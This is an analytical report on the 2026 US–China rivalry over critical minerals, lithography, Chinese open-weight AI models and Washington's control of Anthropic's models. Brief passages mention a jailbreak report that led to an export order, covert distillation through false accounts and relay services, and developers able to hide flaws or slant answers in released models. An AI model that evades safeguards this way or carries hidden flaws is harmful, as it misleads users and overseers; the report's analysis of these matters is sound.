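The United States is further along with rare earths. MP Materials, the country's only rare-earth miner, produces about 13 per cent of the world's supply at Mountain Pass in California. It made an unexpected adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). It also receives income under a price protection agreement with the Pentagon, the kind of support that Akimitsu recommends. In November the company expected to send its first approved magnets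 to General Motors by the end of the year and to begin producing two heavy rare earths on a commercial scale (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). The heavy elements matter most because they include dysprosium and terbium, for which China still requires licences.

The American supply chain is particularly weak at separating rare earths and turning them into metal. Phoenix Tailings, which recovers rare earths from mining waste, old magnets and disk drives, runs a small refinery in New Hampshire. It has a $500 million Pentagon loan for a much larger plant that will take 14 to 18 months to build, according to *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026).

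Rare earth projects outside China may find money more easily than experience. MP Materials had help from Shenghe Resources, a Chinese company, when it was developing Mountain Pass in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. Notice 62 would make such help much harder to get. China faces the same difficulty in lithography, where its programme relies on people who learned their trade at ASML.

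### Whether mutual dependence restrains either side

There is some evidence that China has shown restraint during the truce. In December 2024 and October 2025 Beijing responded to new American export controls within ten days. In November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing complained but extended its suspension of the gallium ban. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

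Chinese leverage did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls, and the summit left the dispute over them unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At most, that leverage may have helped win concessions such as the H200 sales. Beijing may also have held back in November because the licences still in force already gave it enough leverage, or because it was waiting for the January deadline.

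Both governments are paying to reduce their dependence on each other. Waltz argued that states try either to control what they depend on or to depend on it less. Washington is lending money to refiners and tightening rules against Chinese minerals in American weapons, while Beijing is funding lithography machines and memory factories. Both are showing restraint under the truce, which also gives them time to become less dependent.

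The order of events in gallium fits Farrell and Newman's argument better than structural realism. China already dominated production in 2020, when the index was 9,401, and Western governments and companies accepted this near monopoly for years even though they regarded China as a rival. The wave of recovery projects came only after Beijing began to use its position by imposing licences in 2023.

### Which side can replace its supplier first

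Control over minerals gives a different kind of leverage from control over lithography machines. A factory uses up its gallium and sputtering targets, so an embargo disrupts production as soon as stocks run out. A lithography machine already in China can keep printing chips for years if it gets parts and maintenance. China can therefore cause damage faster, while the Dutch and American restrictions mainly limit how much China can expand its chipmaking capacity.

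The West should find it easier to replace what it buys from China. Recovering gallium requires new equipment at existing plants, and Phoenix Tailings expects to build its refinery in less than two years. Mines take longer. Akimitsu cites estimates of four to five years to build one at a known deposit and a decade or more from discovery to first production. After a plant opens, its operators also need time to learn to make consistent material, and one American refinery would not replace China, which processes 90 per cent of the world's supply. Given these constraints, the United States and its allies could plausibly meet their most urgent needs in the early 2030s, provided governments keep supporting prices when Chinese refiners undercut them.

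ASML and its partners took 22 years to get from the first commercial research on EUV to its use in factories. AI Futures Project's forecasts put large-scale production on Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. If both estimates are roughly right, China will lose much of its mineral leverage several years before the Netherlands and the United States lose theirs over lithography. That would give Beijing a reason to use its leverage, or trade it for better access to chips, while American factories still need Chinese refineries.

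## Chinese open-weight models and the American lead

Muhanna's second indicator of digital unipolarity is that American companies stay ahead in AI models. As of December 2026, they still build the most capable models, but counts differ on whether they also release the most. On one popular platform, Chinese models handle most of the traffic. Chinese companies have also published many of their best models as files that anyone can download, which are harder to stop at a border than minerals or lithography machines.

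### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released the first such models only four months earlier. R1 wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, the American company xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power to train Grok 3, which came out four weeks after R1 and scored about the same. R1's ability to reason before answering probably made up for much of the difference in computing power.

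American companies then pulled away again. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) estimates from Epoch's chart that the best American model led the best Chinese model by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 appeared and 9 points by November 2025.

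Chinese companies narrowed the American lead again in 2026, this time with several doing so within a few months. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 then reached the top of a global ranking for coding tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 16 July the start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat the leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic in one test of website coding, and the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the reaction.

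Moonshot's K3 has not yet caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on Epoch's index.

### How many months behind

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), has published the most detailed estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

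CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales θ so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving any given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

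The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but both models scored at least 96 per cent, so the contests were too easy to separate them. On three harder tests that DeepSeek had not reported, covering hacking, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its set-up.

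Other testers found smaller gaps later in the year. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). After K3 appeared, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap from their own reading of the evidence.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
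| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier | 3 to 5 |
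| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier | At least 4, probably 6 |

Epoch's May figure and UK AISI's figure compare open models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the best open models.

The July estimates are also biased by their timing. A company catches up when it releases a model and then falls behind until its next release, so measuring just after a Chinese launch gives the smallest gap. American companies have since released stronger models. K3 was also weaker in some fields than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

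The amount of progress in a month also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, and at that rate K3's five-point deficit equals about four months of progress. But Epoch also found that open models were 8 points and four months behind in early 2026, which implies that the frontier was rising by about 24 points a year. At that rate, five points equals only two and a half months. Mowshowitz made the same observation about K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

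News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures cannot all come from the same data series.

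Earlier editions of Stanford's index took this comparison from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. If the 2026 figure also comes from Arena, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points on a typical top score of 1,500, and people would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. Both models can handle most everyday questions, so they could score similarly on Arena and still differ widely on hard tasks.

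### Counting models and counting users

Epoch's sample of AI models released in 2025 includes 79 from China and 68 from the United States. Stanford's index counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). The counts differ because the two lists have different criteria for inclusion. A company that publishes one model in six sizes may appear once or six times, and a list of "notable" models depends on its compilers' judgement of importance.

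The trend within a single series is more informative. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024, so the American share of the two countries' total fell from 73 per cent that year to 63 per cent a year later. But release counts are a poor guide to power, because they don't measure how widely models are used or how important those uses are.

Use is harder to measure. Chinese models took about 66 per cent of traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, the routing service that Akimitsu used to measure concentration among models. Its customers can switch models by changing a line of code, so it attracts people who shop around on price. Its figures leave out people who use companies' own apps and businesses that have contracts with OpenAI or buy models through Amazon. They also leave out models that companies download and run privately, an omission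 that probably understates Chinese use.

OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Cheap models get the jobs that need the most tokens. If American models cost five times as much per token on average, Chinese models with 66 per cent of the tokens would account for only 28 per cent of the spending.

Downloads are another partial measure. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Not every Chinese model benefits from this. CAISI found that in its first month Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.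 By that measure, the American model had at least twice as many early downloads as R1.

The clearest evidence of Chinese success is that some American companies use Chinese open-weight models when they could have bought American ones. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on these companies, which include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies find the models cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairs called their use a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as a replacement.

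A list of well-known companies does not show how common the practice is, and the chairs had a policy to promote. Still, these companies had access to every American model on the market and evidently decided that, for some jobs, a few months' lead was not worth the price. Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from spreading a technology widely. If he is right, the companies' choice is good for the American economy, even though it is bad for American model companies.

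### What happens once a model is public

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on a single hard drive. Once thousands of people have copied it, Moonshot cannot withdraw it, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can find and delete every copy. Congress could ban American companies from using it, as the House chairs propose for some companies, but a bank in Brazil could still use it.

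In Farrell and Newman's terms, a downloaded model therefore gives China neither a panopticon nor a chokepoint. A developer could still train a model to slant its answers or hide a flaw in it. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese, though much less so in English. Moonshot could also stop publishing new versions, which would leave customers with a model that slowly falls behind.

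Developers keep a little control through licences. TechInformed reports that anyone may use, change and redistribute K3, but that large companies selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot can enforce this requirement mainly against companies that a lawsuit could hurt.

Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese developers get around their shortage of chips, because customers supply their own. Those chips are mostly American (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model in November, and Nvidia publishes guidance on running Chinese models on its hardware. A company that offers Moonshot's K3 model and has annual sales above $20 million has to negotiate terms with Moonshot, so American data centres can bring in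 revenue for a Chinese laboratory.

Bresnick and colleagues see this as a contradiction in American policy, since exporting more chips helps Chinese models to spread. It is also a problem for Cai Cuihong's theory that the pillars of American digital power support one another. In Cai's account, platforms spread American technology abroad, but here they are spreading a competitor's. But Washington keeps some leverage that it would lose if the same models ran on Huawei chips. It could order American cloud companies to stop offering the models, though that would drive customers towards clouds it does not control. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* notes that Huawei already sells governments complete packages of data centres, chips and training.

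The release of open-weight models is weak evidence that the Chinese state is balancing against the United States. Beijing supports open release, and CSIS cites a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. But a company with few chips and little reputation abroad has good commercial reasons to give away a model and charge for related services.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also narrow the gap by training on the output of a better model, a technique called distillation. It sends the better model, or teacher, a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. For each question *x* and answer *y*, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

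−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The sum is small when the student would have written nearly the same thing.

Copying an answer takes much less work than discovering it. A laboratory that teaches a model to fix software may let it fail hundreds of times before it finds a repair that works, but a second model can be trained on that repair alone, a method called distillation. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones. American companies object when competitors use false accounts to distill their models in violation of their terms of service.

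Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing so on a very large scale. SCSP relays Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude: more than 28.8 million by operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Many of the requests went through "transfer stations", relay services that hide where a customer is. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

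These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and they cover different periods. Even if they are accurate, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the strength of a company's models. Moonshot accounts for less than 8 per cent of the exchanges and DeepSeek for well under 1 per cent, yet both built some of China's strongest models. Either a small number of well-chosen answers is enough, or the companies' own engineering matters more.

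The effect of American companies' improved defences against distillation is better evidence. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed the date partly because of these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source expects the new limits on renting chips abroad to delay the release into 2027. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, though, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

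Distillation makes the gap a misleading measure of independent Chinese ability. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate capabilities that China developed itself from those it derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on the United States, they would slow down too and have trouble overtaking. But this dependence does not help a government that wants to withhold frontier capabilities, because some of them will leak into Chinese models as long as American companies sell their best models to the public.

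### Would a lead compound?

Some people expect a lead of months to soon become too large to close. AI models already write code and run experiments for the laboratories that build them. If better models speed up research, the laboratory with the best model will build the next one sooner, and that model will speed up research further. Segal warns that the gap between AI powers and their followers could grow so wide that middle-sized countries never catch up.

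Whether China would fall behind in the same way depends on how soon it gets similar tools. Suppose it starts six months behind and AI then doubles the speed of American research. Over the next year, American laboratories make as much progress as they would have made in 24 months at the old speed. If Chinese research stays at the old speed, it makes 12 months of progress, and the gap grows from 6 months to 18. If Chinese laboratories get equally useful AI after six months, they make 6 months of progress in the first half of the year and 12 in the second, so the gap grows to 12 months and stays there. American laboratories now make that much progress in six months, so China is still six months behind on the calendar, although the gap in capability has doubled.

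The best evidence that research has sped up comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A loss of *L* corresponds to a perplexity of e^L, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would produce a rapid series of many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

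METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Past experience would have suggested a slowdown, because loss usually follows the scaling law L = E + aC^−b, where *C* is computing power, *E* is a floor that no model can get below, and *a* and *b* are constants. Under this law, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the last.

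This is a striking change, but the record does not separate AI's contribution from those of better data, more chips and human ideas. Two months earlier, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI had reviewed what OpenAI and Anthropic had published and found no strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration, as he told Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. He was most impressed that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding tool, was doubling every month, though they might just have been switching from ChatGPT. The November record is stronger evidence than the Codex spending because it measures the models themselves.

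Neither source shows that the American lead is growing. The acceleration at OpenAI began in early 2026, but the public gap on Epoch's index shrank from about 9 points in November 2025 to 5 in July 2026. OpenAI may have made gains that had not reached its products by July, in which case the gap should widen in 2027.

Imitation and falling costs make it harder for the United States to widen its lead. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, excluding training, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who waits eight months for a Chinese model as good as today's best American one will pay less than a fifth of today's price, which explains why many buyers are content to wait. Chinese researchers can also use American models in their own work, so they share in any speed-up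 those models bring to research.

Both forces weaken if the leader keeps its best models to itself, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Mythos Preview. Competitors cannot distil a model without being able to query it. A laboratory that expects its lead to compound therefore has a reason to stop selling its best model and use it only for research, though it would lose the income that pays for its chips.

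### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that other states would not let one state's lead in AI keep growing. A state with far better AI than its rivals could disarm them, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and could respond by spying on the project, then by corrupting its training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Since large data centres are hard to hide and protect, each state should expect a bid for dominance to fail, which should deter it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

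The argument is an extreme form of structural realism, in which states balance by sabotage because they have no time to build their own capabilities. But rivals would have to recognise the dangerous moment, and there may not be one if AI research speeds up gradually. Laboratories can also spread their work over many sites. A cyberattack might delay the leader by only a few weeks, and an air strike on Arizona would start a war with a nuclear power.

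The atomic monopoly also casts some doubt on the theory. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by spying and building its own. The United States never attacked the Soviet programme, although it alone had atomic weapons for four years.

China has responded to the American lead in models mostly by learning from American models. A state that can stay a few months behind at modest cost has little reason to risk a war. China would have more reason to do so if the United States cut off chips, stopped distillation and kept its best models secret all at once. Those policies are the most likely to produce a lasting lead, but they are also the most likely to make sabotage attractive.

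### A lead worth having

Muhanna's indicator requires only that American companies stay ahead, and they are ahead. But a lead matters for control only if losing access to American models would hurt those cut off. A reasonable threshold is that the best American model on sale should be at least 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one, averaged over two years so that a single launch cannot decide the result. At least two independent testers should find this lead on tests that the developers did not choose, and the gap in capability should be steady or growing. The 12-month figure is a judgement, but a lead of that length would give American users time to build a new capability into their work before anyone without access to American models could match it.

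The American lead falls well short of this. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates in 2026 range from three to eight months. The difference in points has also shrunk since 2023, though not steadily. Models have spread far faster than lithography machines, as Gilli and Gilli's work on complex technology would suggest.

The new restrictions could widen the gap. If a Chinese company releases a model every six months and is four months behind at each release, its lag grows from four months to ten between releases and averages seven. Moonshot fears it will need a year between releases. Its lag would then grow to 16 months and average ten, still short of the threshold. But Moonshot is only one of dozens of strong Chinese laboratories, according to Gul, so another company would probably release a model in between.

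## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview: does the state or the company control the model?

Private companies hold the American lead in AI models. Structural realists rank states by their capabilities, and would count a model built in San Francisco as an American capability, much as they would count the output of a private steel mill. That makes sense only if the government can use the models when it needs them and keep them from its rivals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models and decided for itself who would receive its most powerful model. It then took two newer models offline after an order from the Commerce Department.

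### Who received the model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which could help attackers as much as defenders. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their own software first.

Anthropic's 11 named launch partners include the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. All 11 are based in the United States, and JPMorganChase is the only bank. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 more on 2 June, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that these were in more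 than 15 countries. A foreign bank or ministry that wanted the model needed an American company's approval, and no treaty entitled an ally to access.

Anthropic drew up the terms of access to Mythos itself, but the US government was closely involved. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the government's part. Anthropic briefed senior officials before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and White House officials discussed working together. The order also cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

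### Washington takes two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. UK AISI had helped the US government and others test those safeguards. A small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5.

At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access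 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The letter did not explain the government's concern. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, Amazon had reportedly given officials a report on a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but if it was right, officials had acted on one American company's report about another and misjudged what it showed.

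The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. Vetted organisations can now apply for a newer version, Mythos 5.2. The public gets the same underlying model with more safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

The government had shown that it could deny a frontier model to foreigners within hours, but it could not target them precisely. Americans also lost the models for 18 days, including any who were using Mythos 5 to repair their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. With such checks in place, the next order could be narrower, which would also make it easier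 for Washington to issue.

### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began months before Mythos. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

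In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, even though the second implied that the Pentagon needed it.

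Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to Segal, the American military was using Claude in its operations in Iran when the Pentagon made the designation.

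### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for public criticism of the government, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what the Pentagon asks the model to do.

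In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according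 to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

At the same hearing, Katsas said AI changes so quickly that it made little difference whether the worry was about the model in use or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. Lin's strongest evidence concerns a model that the Pentagon already has. Anthropic cannot reach that copy, so the state controls it in practice. But the copy soon becomes outdated, and only the company can supply its successor. A government that seized every Claude model on its servers would keep a frontier capability for only a few months unless it also had the researchers.

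On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. This is much less than Hegseth announced in February. The legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, before Lin's final ruling, the Justice Department had already told the California court that the designation still allowed contractors to use Claude for other work. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Michael said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

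### Are the laboratories powers in their own right?

In his 1979 book, Waltz accepted that companies and other non-state actors can be important, but argued that states set the terms on which they operate. A government may leave an industry alone for years and then change the rules when they no longer suit it. A government overruling a company is therefore consistent with his theory. He also noted that companies go out of existence far more often than states do.

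The opposing view is that AI laboratories hold something governments need and cannot make themselves. Segal cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. Segal adds that these companies could set safety standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content moderation. Money is part of the reason. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington spent on non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year. The private figure includes investment in many companies that build no frontier models.

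Anthropic's compliance in June counts against Bremmer's language of sovereignty. The company thought the order was a mistake but complied the same evening. It challenged the Pentagon in American courts, under American law, and estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Segal's claim about dependence holds up better. The government labelled Anthropic a threat to national security and within weeks was discussing how to use its next model. The government also seems to have relied on companies to tell it what that model's successors could do.

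The Pentagon could risk a quarrel with Anthropic because the company had competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. While several laboratories have similar models, a government can usually find one willing to accept its terms. If one laboratory moved a year ahead of the rest, its refusal would harm the military much more. The kind of lead that would most strengthen the United States against China could therefore weaken Washington's position against the company that held it.

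On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, lead the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force will consult AI companies, religious organisations, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House now regards the models as a security matter.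 But the task force has no legal power over developers beyond what its members' agencies already have.

### What Washington can order a developer to do

Most of the powers that Washington has used so far stop something from happening.

| Power | What it allows | Use against model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep technology from foreign nationals | Used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, lifted after 18 days |
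| Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Exclude a supplier from government systems and contracts | Used in March 2026; appeals court upheld it, rehearing requested |
| Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Used in March 2026; district court found it unlawful |
| Presidential order to federal agencies | End the agencies' use of a product | Used in February 2026; district court ruled against all nine agencies that it found had taken final action to stop using Claude |
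| Ordinary purchasing | Set contract terms or choose another supplier | Used throughout |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies put government orders first | Threatened in February 2026 but not carried out |

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the government's main power to compel supply. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on their largest training runs, in an order that Trump revoked in 2025. Forcing a company to supply a product is much harder than forcing it to file a report. The act suits a factory that can fill the army's order before anyone else's. It is much less clear that the act could make Anthropic license Claude on terms the company had refused, or train a new model to do what the old one would not. Even if the courts allowed it, the researchers needed to build a good model could resign.

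Export controls are the strongest power on the list, but Congress did not design them for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and argued in June that it should do so under a law with a transparent process and technical evidence. The government had no such process when it had doubts about Fable 5, so it used a rule about foreigners to shut the product down in the United States.

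### A usable capability with two owners

The American state can use American models, so structural realists are broadly right to count them as American capabilities. The military had Claude on its systems for two years, the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos within weeks of its release, and another supplier stepped in when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Waltz's list of capabilities also includes political competence, which covers getting useful work out of private industry. But the theory doesn't account for how much the state's use of these models depends on the companies' consent. Washington can withhold a frontier model from the world much more reliably than it can obtain one on its own terms.

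Allies' access to the best models therefore depends on decisions by both an American company and the US government. In April the company decided which foreign organisations could use Mythos Preview. In June the government cut off foreigners without notice, and the only reported reason concerned China. British officials had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order made no exception for them or for any other ally. When access to Mythos 5 resumed, American organisations got it first.

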